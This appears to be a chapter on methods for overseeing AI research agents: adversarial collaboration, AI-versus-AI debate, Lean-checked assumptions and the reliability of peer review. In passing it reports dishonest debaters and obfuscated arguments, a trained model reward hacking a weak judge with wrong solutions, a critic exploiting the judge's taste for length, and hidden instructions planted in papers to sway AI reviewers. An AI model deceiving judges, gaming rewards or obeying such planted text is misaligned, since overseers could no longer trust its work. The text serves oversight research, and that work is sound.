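The method is harder to apply when the disagreement is about the distant future. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and generalist forecasters differed widely on the risk that AI poses to humanity. The institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

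According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the project brought together 22 people in two groups. The "concerned" group, made up of specialists, put the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, mainly superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after weeks of discussion.

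The participants could not run an experiment on the year 2100, so they looked for cruxes, which they defined as questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. Even one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups. If two groups expect broadly similar things by 2030 and disagree only about what happens afterwards, no observation before 2030 can narrow the gap much.

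The researchers found little sign that the groups had simply misunderstood each other. They attributed more of the gap to different expectations about the longer term and to different views of how the world works that went beyond AI. The groups were much closer when they considered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast for these harms was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do severe damage and what form it would take, which readers could not have learned from either side's headline forecast.

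*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal version of the study, presents it as an exploration of the method's limits. Part of the problem was that 11 people on each side can't represent everyone who holds their view. But a larger group would have faced the same shortage of early evidence. Alignment researchers will often face this shortage too when they disagree about systems that do not exist yet.

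### Does the method work?

Adversarial collaborations have a poor record of getting either side to concede. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 researchers from 13 projects. Tetlock and Clark had reason to hope for favourable results, since they founded a project at the University of Pennsylvania to promote the method. About 34% of the participants said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. No participant said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough.

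One explanation is that researchers defend their theories whatever the results. Another is that both sides were often partly right, as Latham and Erez were. An arbiter of several collaborations told Isch and colleagues that the results so far had not justified a complete change of mind and tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. The survey can't be used to separate these explanations, because it relied on self-reports and did not measure participants' beliefs before and after the collaborations.

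The participants were more positive about the research itself, which most rated as better than their other work and none rated as worse. Serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 would take part again, nine of them only under particular conditions. Some valued having to justify choices that another team might find arbitrary. Arbiters, who saw both teams' preferred designs, noticed that either team working alone could have reached a confident conclusion that contradicted the other's.

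These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, but nobody who had started a collaboration and failed to complete it replied. People whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer, and those who expect their theory to fail may never agree to collaborate. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its leading proponents refuse.

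A better reason to use the method is its effect on observers. Nautilus reports that Kahneman thought a collaboration could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer much the same about Cogitate. Someone with no stake in either theory can now look up what each side expected and see which expectations failed. It is less clear whether many observers do change their minds. Isch and colleagues surveyed only participants, and Lau told Zimmer that the challenges did not seem to have affected the theories at all.

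These collaborations take a lot of time and work. Cogitate took seven years and eight laboratories. Most participants in the survey found their collaborations harder than ordinary projects, mainly because they had to agree on definitions and methods before they could start. Isch and colleagues conclude that the method suits the limited number of disputes in which the disagreement is genuine and well defined and the people have the right temperament.

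According to the encyclopedia article *Adversarial collaboration*, Tetlock expects the method to be most useful in a "murky middle", where conditions for testing theories are less than ideal but not hopeless. Cogitate's theorists disagreed about almost everything, but they could agree on what an electrode measures. The AI forecasters had almost nothing relevant to score before 2030, even though they could agree on how to score a prediction. Claims about today's language models are more like Cogitate's case, and researchers can get the data to test them much faster.

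### Rivals for an agent's claim

Much of the work in Cogitate went into collecting and analysing brain recordings. When the subject is a language model, a research agent can do the equivalent work in hours, so the slow part is getting people to agree on the test. An overseer could ask two researchers who disagree about an agent's claim to write conflicting predictions for the agent's next experiment, then have software run the experiment. This might take the researchers a day or two, which is too long to spend on every claim an agent produces but reasonable for a claim that other research or a safety decision depends on.

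The agent that made the claim should not run the test, because it has in effect taken a side. Cogitate kept its theorists away from data collection and analysis for the same reason. A different agent can run the experiment with a program that both researchers have read. The researchers should also write down their predictions before they see the first agent's exploratory results.

Assigning agents to the rival theories would take even fewer resources, with one agent arguing for the claim, another for its rival, and a third acting as arbiter. Miao and colleagues found that agents with opposing personas tend to choose analyses that favour their side, and an adversarial procedure makes some use of this bias. Each agent has a reason to look for faults in the other's design, and neither can choose the analysis alone after seeing the data. The agents have to produce an experiment, and its result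 does not depend on which of them argues better, unlike a debate in which two AIs try to persuade a judge.

The arrangement has weaknesses that human collaborations mostly avoid. An agent may misstate the theory it represents, so that the test refutes a position nobody holds. A person who believes the theory should check the agent's predictions before the experiment runs. Agents may also agree too easily, because they lack the reputations that lead human adversaries to argue over a design for months. In Gao and Xiao's finance experiment, agents converged largely by copying highly rated reports, and two agents designing a test could similarly settle on a convenient one.

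Because agents can share blind spots, an overseer should repeat the negotiation with many pairs, ideally using models from different companies, and read the designs that only one or two pairs proposed. But the most useful contribution may come from a human sceptic who thinks the claim is wrong for a reason no agent has mentioned.

### Testing the probe against its rival

The invented agent claims that its probe detects when the model intends to deceive. A sceptic thinks the probe detects an instruction to lie, because the agent trained it on transcripts in which somebody had told the model to lie. After the agent retrained the probe on transcripts matched for length, the probe scored 0.81 on lies that nobody had told the model to tell, which counts against the simplest version of the sceptic's explanation. But the sceptic can reply that each scenario gave the model such an obvious reason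 to lie that it worked as an instruction.

That reply could go on rescuing the rival explanation indefinitely, so the arbiter asks the sceptic to say now which scenarios contain such a hint. Both sides rate every scenario before anyone computes a score, and the test uses only those that both accept as free of hints. They then agree on four kinds of case:

| Case | If the probe detects intent | If the probe detects an instruction |
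|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the model to lie, and it lies | High | High |
| Someone tells the model to lie, but it answers truthfully | Low | High |
| Nobody tells the model to lie, but it lies | High | Low |
| Nobody tells the model to lie, and it answers truthfully | Low | Low |

"High" means the probe flags at least 60% of responses, and "low" means at most 20%. The top and bottom rows are controls. If either gives the wrong result, something is broken and the test doesn't count. The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. The parties also agree on what to conclude from results that neither expects. If both middle rows are high, the probe may respond to anything that brings lying to mind. If both are low, it may respond only when the model obeys an instruction to lie.

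Before the test, the arbiter asks each side how likely it thinks its opponent's explanation is to lose, and how much that would matter. Suppose the test "passes" if both middle rows come out as the intent explanation predicts:

| | Belief that the probe detects intent | Chance that the test passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender of the claim | 80% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
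| Sceptic | 14% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Each person's current belief should equal the average of their two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. For the defender, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, and for the sceptic, 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%. If the numbers did not add up, one of them would be misjudging how much the result should matter. The gap between them is now 66 percentage points and would shrink to 40 after a pass or 30 after a failure, so the test is worth running for either result. The AI forecasters had no question that came close to this.

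Suppose the probe flags 64% of the uninstructed lies, as the defender predicted, but also 45% of the truthful answers that the model gave after someone told it to lie. That second figure is higher than the defender's prediction allows and lower than the sceptic's requires. The test has failed, and by their own figures the defender's confidence should drop to 40% and the sceptic's to 10%. Both might prefer to say that the probe responds partly to lying and partly to the instruction. This new hypothesis is sensible, but the parties should register a test of it before anyone relies on it.

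Even a clear pass would not have answered Snyder's objection. A probe that detects statements the model believes to be false would give the same results in all four rows as one that detects intent, because the model makes such a statement whenever it lies. Neither party raised this possibility, so their experiment could not address it. The overseer would still need the earlier comparison between a listener who will rely on a false statement and one who already knows the truth.

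## Debate between AIs and breaking claims into checkable steps

An adversarial collaboration takes days at best, so an overseer can run one for only a few of an agent's claims. Many disputes need no new experiment because the evidence is already in the agent's files, but the relevant piece is hard to find among thousands of pages of logs. Debate is a method for finding it. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and each has an incentive to point out anything that weakens the other's case. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that aim to let people supervise AI work they cannot judge unaided.

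### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. A developer would train a model by having it play both sides many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself.

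In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of these points but can follow each one. The debaters don't have to list everything relevant, because each only needs to answer the other's best point.

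Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might show the judge, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. If lying is harder, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether lying is harder in a given setting.

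"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment with AI debaters, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

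### From 1,024 steps to one

Debate can greatly shorten an argument. Suppose Alice has run a program that adds up 1,024 entries, and Bob thinks her final total is wrong. The judge has no time to redo 1,024 additions, so Alice must also state the total after entry 512. If Bob accepts that figure, the dispute narrows to the last 512 entries, and if he rejects it, to the first 512. Either way, they agree on the total at the start of that stretch and disagree on the total at its end. Alice then states the total at the middle of the stretch, and they repeat the procedure.

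The disputed stretch shrinks to 512 entries, then 256, and so on until one entry is left after ten halvings. Alice and Bob might then agree that the total after entry 699 was 34,910 and that entry 700 is 45, while Alice says the new total is 34,965 and Bob says it is 34,955. The judge only has to add 45 to 34,910 to see that Bob wins. Twice as many entries would need only one more halving, and a million would need about 20 in all.

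Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers and for checking a simulation. They also describe its power using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who has time only for a quick check of a single AI's answer can settle only problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

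This works for the additions because each has one right result and Bob can calculate it. It fails for a simulation that includes chance events. Alice could choose the outcome of each event so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and Bob could not point to a wrong step. Data analysis poses a similar problem. If an agent makes 50 choices that are each defensible but all favour the same conclusion, halving the list of choices will never lead to the mistake.

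### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano. In amplification, a person who can't answer a question splits it into smaller ones, has an AI answer those, and combines the answers. The developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly. The improved AI can then answer the parts of a harder question, and the cycle repeats.

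Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses AIs to help people evaluate work. A reward model learns from people's ratings to score what an AI produces, and developers use the scores to train that AI. They start with tasks people can judge unaided, such as summarising a log or checking a statistical test. These AIs then help people rate something harder, such as a whole research paper, and developers use those ratings to train the next AI.

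Splitting a task helps only if someone asks about the part that is wrong. In amplification, a person or an AI trained to imitate one has to think of that question. In debate, the opponent wins by finding the question, even if no person would have thought to ask it. This gives debate an advantage when agents make mistakes that people don't expect.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block most of them. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. When the debaters are AIs, the opponent can counter this by cross-examining a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to later arguments, so it can't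 adjust its answers to fit them.

They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but nobody has found them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, and argues that there are none below a certain number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if he could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which nobody knows how to do.

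Halving doesn't help Bob here, because he has to guess which half to attack and will almost always end up at a true statement. The same would happen with the 1,024 additions if Bob knew from some other source that the total was wrong but couldn't recalculate it. If only one entry were wrong and he had the judge check ten at random, the chance of finding the mistake would be about 1%.

A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest one may look the same as an obfuscated one. Experts often know things from experience that would take a very long chain of reasoning to justify to a layperson. A dishonest opponent can then claim that the chain must contain a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument. The judge may not be able to tell the two arguments apart by checking steps, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is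 correct.

These arguments are also easy to construct. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has introduced enough false assumptions to support the answer. An agent that wants reviewers to approve its paper could do this without meaning to mislead anyone.

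Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few flaws.

### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic can express doubt without having to locate the mistake. The debaters have different jobs:

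1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the scoring compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. Alice gains points if the probability moved in the direction she predicted and loses points if it moved the other way. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

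Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is too low by 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, he is off by at most one point. Alice gains very little from an argument that could have won an ordinary debate.

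An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she can answer every subquestion her argument raises and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small ρ.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs every one of 1,000 steps to be right, ρ is 1,000, because a single error would overturn it.

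When the only argument for a claim is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. Bob can still win on average against false arguments, whether or not they are stable, so a lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The proofs concern average scores over many questions, because the purpose is to train honest debaters, so they do not guarantee the verdict on any one claim. Their upper bound on the computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

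Three of the July 2026 version's authors found and corrected an error in how the first version's main theorem defined stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still don't know how many real problems have stable arguments. They suggest that a proof checker could handle mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, while debaters argue about evidence from noisy experiments.

### What the experiments found

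Early tests of debate gave conflicting results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that it did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a short story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that it did. Most of the debaters in the 2023 study came from New York University's debate team. They had read the story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time.

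For comparison, other judges took part in consultancy, where they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. These judges were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was not good at defending wrong answers.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives the reasons Michael's team offered for disagreeing with Parrish's team. In the debates Michael's team ran, the judge decided when to stop, could ask questions, and could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

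*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. So is an overseer who has only an agent's paper and the agent's replies to questions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and stronger AI debaters, with software that verified their quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

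The judges in these experiments hadn't read the story. Most could probably have answered the questions if they had, so debate helped partly by pointing them to the right passage. An overseer often has access to all the files but lacks the expertise to interpret them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including some in which the AI judge could see everything but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, but whether it beat having the judge answer alone depended on the task.

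Three studies from 2026 examine judges who lack skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve a programming or logic problem, another agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker AI judge whether it was correct. Debate improved the verdicts compared with consultancy in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

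Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate for its original purpose of training models. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems by satisfying a judge, a weaker Gemini model, without using the correct answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's scores rose. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers.

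The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. A 150-word limit prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The October study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an overseer's situation. Its 507 human participants were not experts in the topics, which included supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and nobody hid a source text from the judges. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy.

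That is a substantial gain, but guessing between two statements gives 50%, so the judges were still wrong very often. The researchers had designed the experiment so that about half the judges would start with a false belief about the general topic. In another test, they asked judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but this could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may also have been due to chance.

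### Why research claims are harder

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. Such questions also tend to come with definite evidence that a debater can show the judge, such as a passage in a story or a test that a program fails. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. Claims about a model's intentions often lack decisive evidence in the same way. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single response and still have nothing to show the judge that would settle whether the model meant to deceive.

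Even the reading experiments included a few ambiguous questions. Michael and colleagues note that debaters then had to argue about what the question's writer had in mind. In a field without settled theory, no question's writer has a known answer in mind, and debaters would do best to work out which school of thought the judge belongs to.

Splitting a claim into smaller questions doesn't necessarily remove the need for contested judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of assessing whether a new model is scheming, where one smaller question is how relevant an experiment is if it used a different model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole claim. Existing protocols assume that one person can answer each small question correctly. Splitting is still worthwhile if the smaller questions are easier than the original,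 but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research. The answers may also be hard to recombine if their errors are correlated.

Debate follows one line of argument at a time, but many scientific conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly if the pieces combine in a simple way, like numbers in a sum, but are unsure whether it works otherwise.

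They also want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled. In a young field, that will often be the right answer, and an overseer would benefit from hearing it. But a judge who accepts it too readily will learn little from debates.

### People approve the assumptions, and a machine checks the steps

In mathematics, a proof checker checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to search for the flawed one. In November, *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposed extending this to other sciences. An AI agent turns a scientific question into a mathematical model, states its assumptions and writes a formal proof of its answer, which a program called Lean checks. A scientist then reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and the agent revises its work if the scientist rejects any of them.

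In one task, someone has drawn ten balls from a box of 50. All ten are black, and the person wants to know how likely the next one is to be black. In similar boxes, 75% of the balls are black on average. An informal answer can easily leave out the assumption that the drawn balls stay out of the box, or fail to say how the proportion of black balls varies between boxes. A formal proof must include both, so the scientist can see them.

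The other tasks were to estimate the number of fish in a lake, decide when to salt water so that it boils sooner, and predict how coffee cools. Two agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each got all four right. The parts the scientist had to read ranged from 16 to 97 lines and made up about an eighth of the proofs' total length. The workload was larger than this because the scientist reviewed up to six versions of a proof.

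Checking the deductive part of a claim in Lean removes the problem of obfuscated arguments from that part, because the agent can't hide a bad inference in a long proof. If Lean accepts the proof, a wrong answer must come from a false assumption or from a formal statement that doesn't match the original question.

But Lean can only derive consequences from what it is given. Data alone cannot prove a general theory, so the agent has to assume something, such as a probability model, before it can prove anything about the evidence. Medvedev and colleagues insist that people must approve these assumptions. That was easy for their tasks because scientists broadly agree on how coffee cools. Where researchers disagree about the assumptions, a verified proof could make a doubtful claim look settled, though it could still help two reviewers find the exact line on which they disagree.

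### Debate compared with adversarial collaboration

| | Debate | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | The overseer asks it, and the debaters choose which part to argue about. | The rivals write it together, usually with an arbiter. |
| Can anyone gather new data? | Normally not. Debaters argue from what they know and can show the judge. | Yes. The rivals design a study to produce the data. |
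| What ends the dispute | The judge gives a verdict once the debaters reach the limit on statements. | The study gives a result whose meaning the rivals agreed on beforehand. |
| What the parties gain from | Convincing the judge at the opponent's expense. | A joint publication, and credit for a fair test whoever was right. |

Debate is faster than an adversarial collaboration like the Cogitate study, and it doesn't need either side to concede. The Cogitate theorists kept their theories after some of their predictions failed, whereas a debate ends with a verdict whether or not the debaters accept it. But that verdict depends on the judge, and a persuasive debater can win with a bad argument.

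Who writes the question also matters. Rivals who write it together can catch an ambiguous word, but if an overseer words it badly, the debaters may argue for whichever reading they expect the judge to prefer.

An overseer could combine the methods by letting a debate end in an experiment:

1. The debaters argue from the existing evidence. If they reach a point that the judge can check, the judge checks it and gives a verdict.
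2. If nothing in the files settles the point, each debater proposes an experiment. Both then state how probable they think each possible result of each experiment is.
3. From the affordable experiments that both debaters accept as relevant, the judge chooses the one on which their probabilities differ most.
4. A different agent runs it, and the debaters' scores depend on the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

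Michael and colleagues scored their human judges partly by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, and the same rule would suit debaters here. A debater who gave the actual result a probability of 80% scores −0.32, one who gave it 10% scores −3.32, and one who gave it 1% scores −6.64. The best strategy is to state an honest probability, because the penalty for false confidence is so large. Barnes and Christiano explain that naming a winner is not enough, because when something has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who claims 99.99% will beat an honest opponent 98% of the time.

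If both debaters assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of every experiment anyone can think of, their dispute is probably about words, and the overseer should settle the definition first. The weak point is the choice of experiment, because a debater could propose a test of a side issue that it is sure to win. The judge therefore still has to decide what is relevant, but that should usually be easier than deciding whether the whole claim is true.

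### Arguing about the probe

In its last test, the invented agent's probe flagged 45% of the truthful answers the model gave after being told to lie. Suppose the agent now claims that in those cases the model intended to lie and then changed its mind. The overseer arranges a debate in which the agent defends this claim and an AI from another company criticizes it.

The critic starts with the files, which show that the probe flagged 90 of 200 truthful answers and that the model's written reasoning mentioned a plan to lie in only 7 of those 90. The critic names a few of the other 83 transcripts, which the judge can read in minutes. The defender replies that a model can plan to lie without writing it down. That is possible, and further argument would be a waste of time because nothing in the files can refute it.

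The debaters therefore propose experiments. The critic suggests having the model translate documents that contain the same instructions to lie, addressed to someone else. A model has no reason to plan a lie while translating, so a probe for intent should rarely flag these responses. The critic says there is an 85% chance that the probe will flag more than 20% of them, and the defender says 15%. When another agent runs the test, the probe flags 38%. The critic scores −0.23 and the defender −2.74. The defender can no longer explain all the false alarms as abandoned lies, because the probe also responds to the text of an instruction.

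Suppose the agent then fixes this fault by retraining the probe, and submits a formal argument that the new probe detects intent. Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the measured results and a list of assumptions. One assumption is that a model intends to deceive whenever it tells a listener something it believes to be false and the listener is likely to rely on it. One reviewer accepts this assumption, but another rejects it because a model might make such statements out of habit, without trying to change what anyone believes. The overseer can't accept the claim about intent based on the proof, but can now ask the reviewers what evidence would distinguish a habit from an intention.

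## Measuring how reliable the reviewers are

At the end of the debate over the invented probe, two reviewers read the same assumption and only one accepted it. All the earlier checks depend on judgements like this. Someone has to decide whether a stand-in is close enough to deception, which analyses are defensible, and which controls a claim must pass. An overseer who relies on these decisions should find out how good the reviewers are. Where there is no ground truth, the overseer can measure how often reviewers agree and test them on other cases where someone knows the answer.

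### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014, its chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a larger repeat in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, one committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

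Even when the members of each committee were unanimous, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers in 2021. They disagreed most about which papers to choose for special presentation. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marks, about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. But they warn against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. They also counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Reviewers' scores had no relationship with citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and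 Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Citations are a rough measure of quality, and the committees judged novelty and interest as well as soundness. Reviewers might agree more often if they judged only whether a result supports its conclusion. Still, an overseer can trust a panel's reasons for rejecting a claim more than its approval.

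### An automated reviewer that matched the humans

Developers now use the 2021 experiment as the standard for judging AI reviewers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It writes five reviews of a paper, then combines them into a decision. They report a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for humans. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects, so guessing would score 50%.

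The two figures come from different conferences. The 69% measures how well the AI reviewer predicted decisions at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, while the 66% is how well one NeurIPS committee predicted the other's decisions. Some of the ICLR decisions could have been in the model's training data, so Yamada and colleagues also tested it on papers from 2025, after that data ended.

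| Reviewer | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it also rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committee, scored against the other committee | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| AI reviewer, ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| AI reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

Despite similar averages, the human committee and the AI reviewer make opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers its counterpart accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. For an overseer who wants to stop unsound claims, the AI reviewer's error is worse, but it is easy to reduce. In a smaller test, adding an instruction to reject when uncertain cut the share of rejected papers that the AI accepted from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of accepted papers that it rejected from 15% to 41%.

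Both numbers measure a reviewer's agreement with a committee's decision, which another committee might well have reversed. They don't measure how often the reviewer is right about the science. A program that had learned only what an accepted paper usually looks like could do well on this test.

### Papers rewritten to please the reviewer

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether appearance alone can raise an AI reviewer's score. They gave a language model a paper and the AI review it had received, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The model ran no new experiments and nobody supervised it, but scores rose by 0.45 points on average. They call this paper laundering. It breaks no conference rule, because authors may use AI to improve their writing. A research agent that revises its draft until an AI reviewer approves does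 much the same thing, even if nobody intends it to cheat.

The AI reviewers' scores also correlated much more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). An overseer who saw three AI reviewers agree could easily conclude that their verdict was sound when they only shared the same preferences.

Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding instructions in a paper that tell an AI reviewer to praise it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test that inserted such instructions into 50 rejected papers and found that AI review systems were still susceptible. One system's scores changed little, possibly because the model that wrote its final review never received the inserted text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also found that current models remain susceptible. An overseer can search a paper for hidden text before any model reads it, but this would not detect laundering.

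### What AI critiques add to human review

AI reviewers seem more useful when they supply criticisms for people to check and let people decide. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they could read a model's critiques.

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track in under a day, for less than $1 each. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found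 something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and the fact that respondents liked a review is weak evidence that it was correct.

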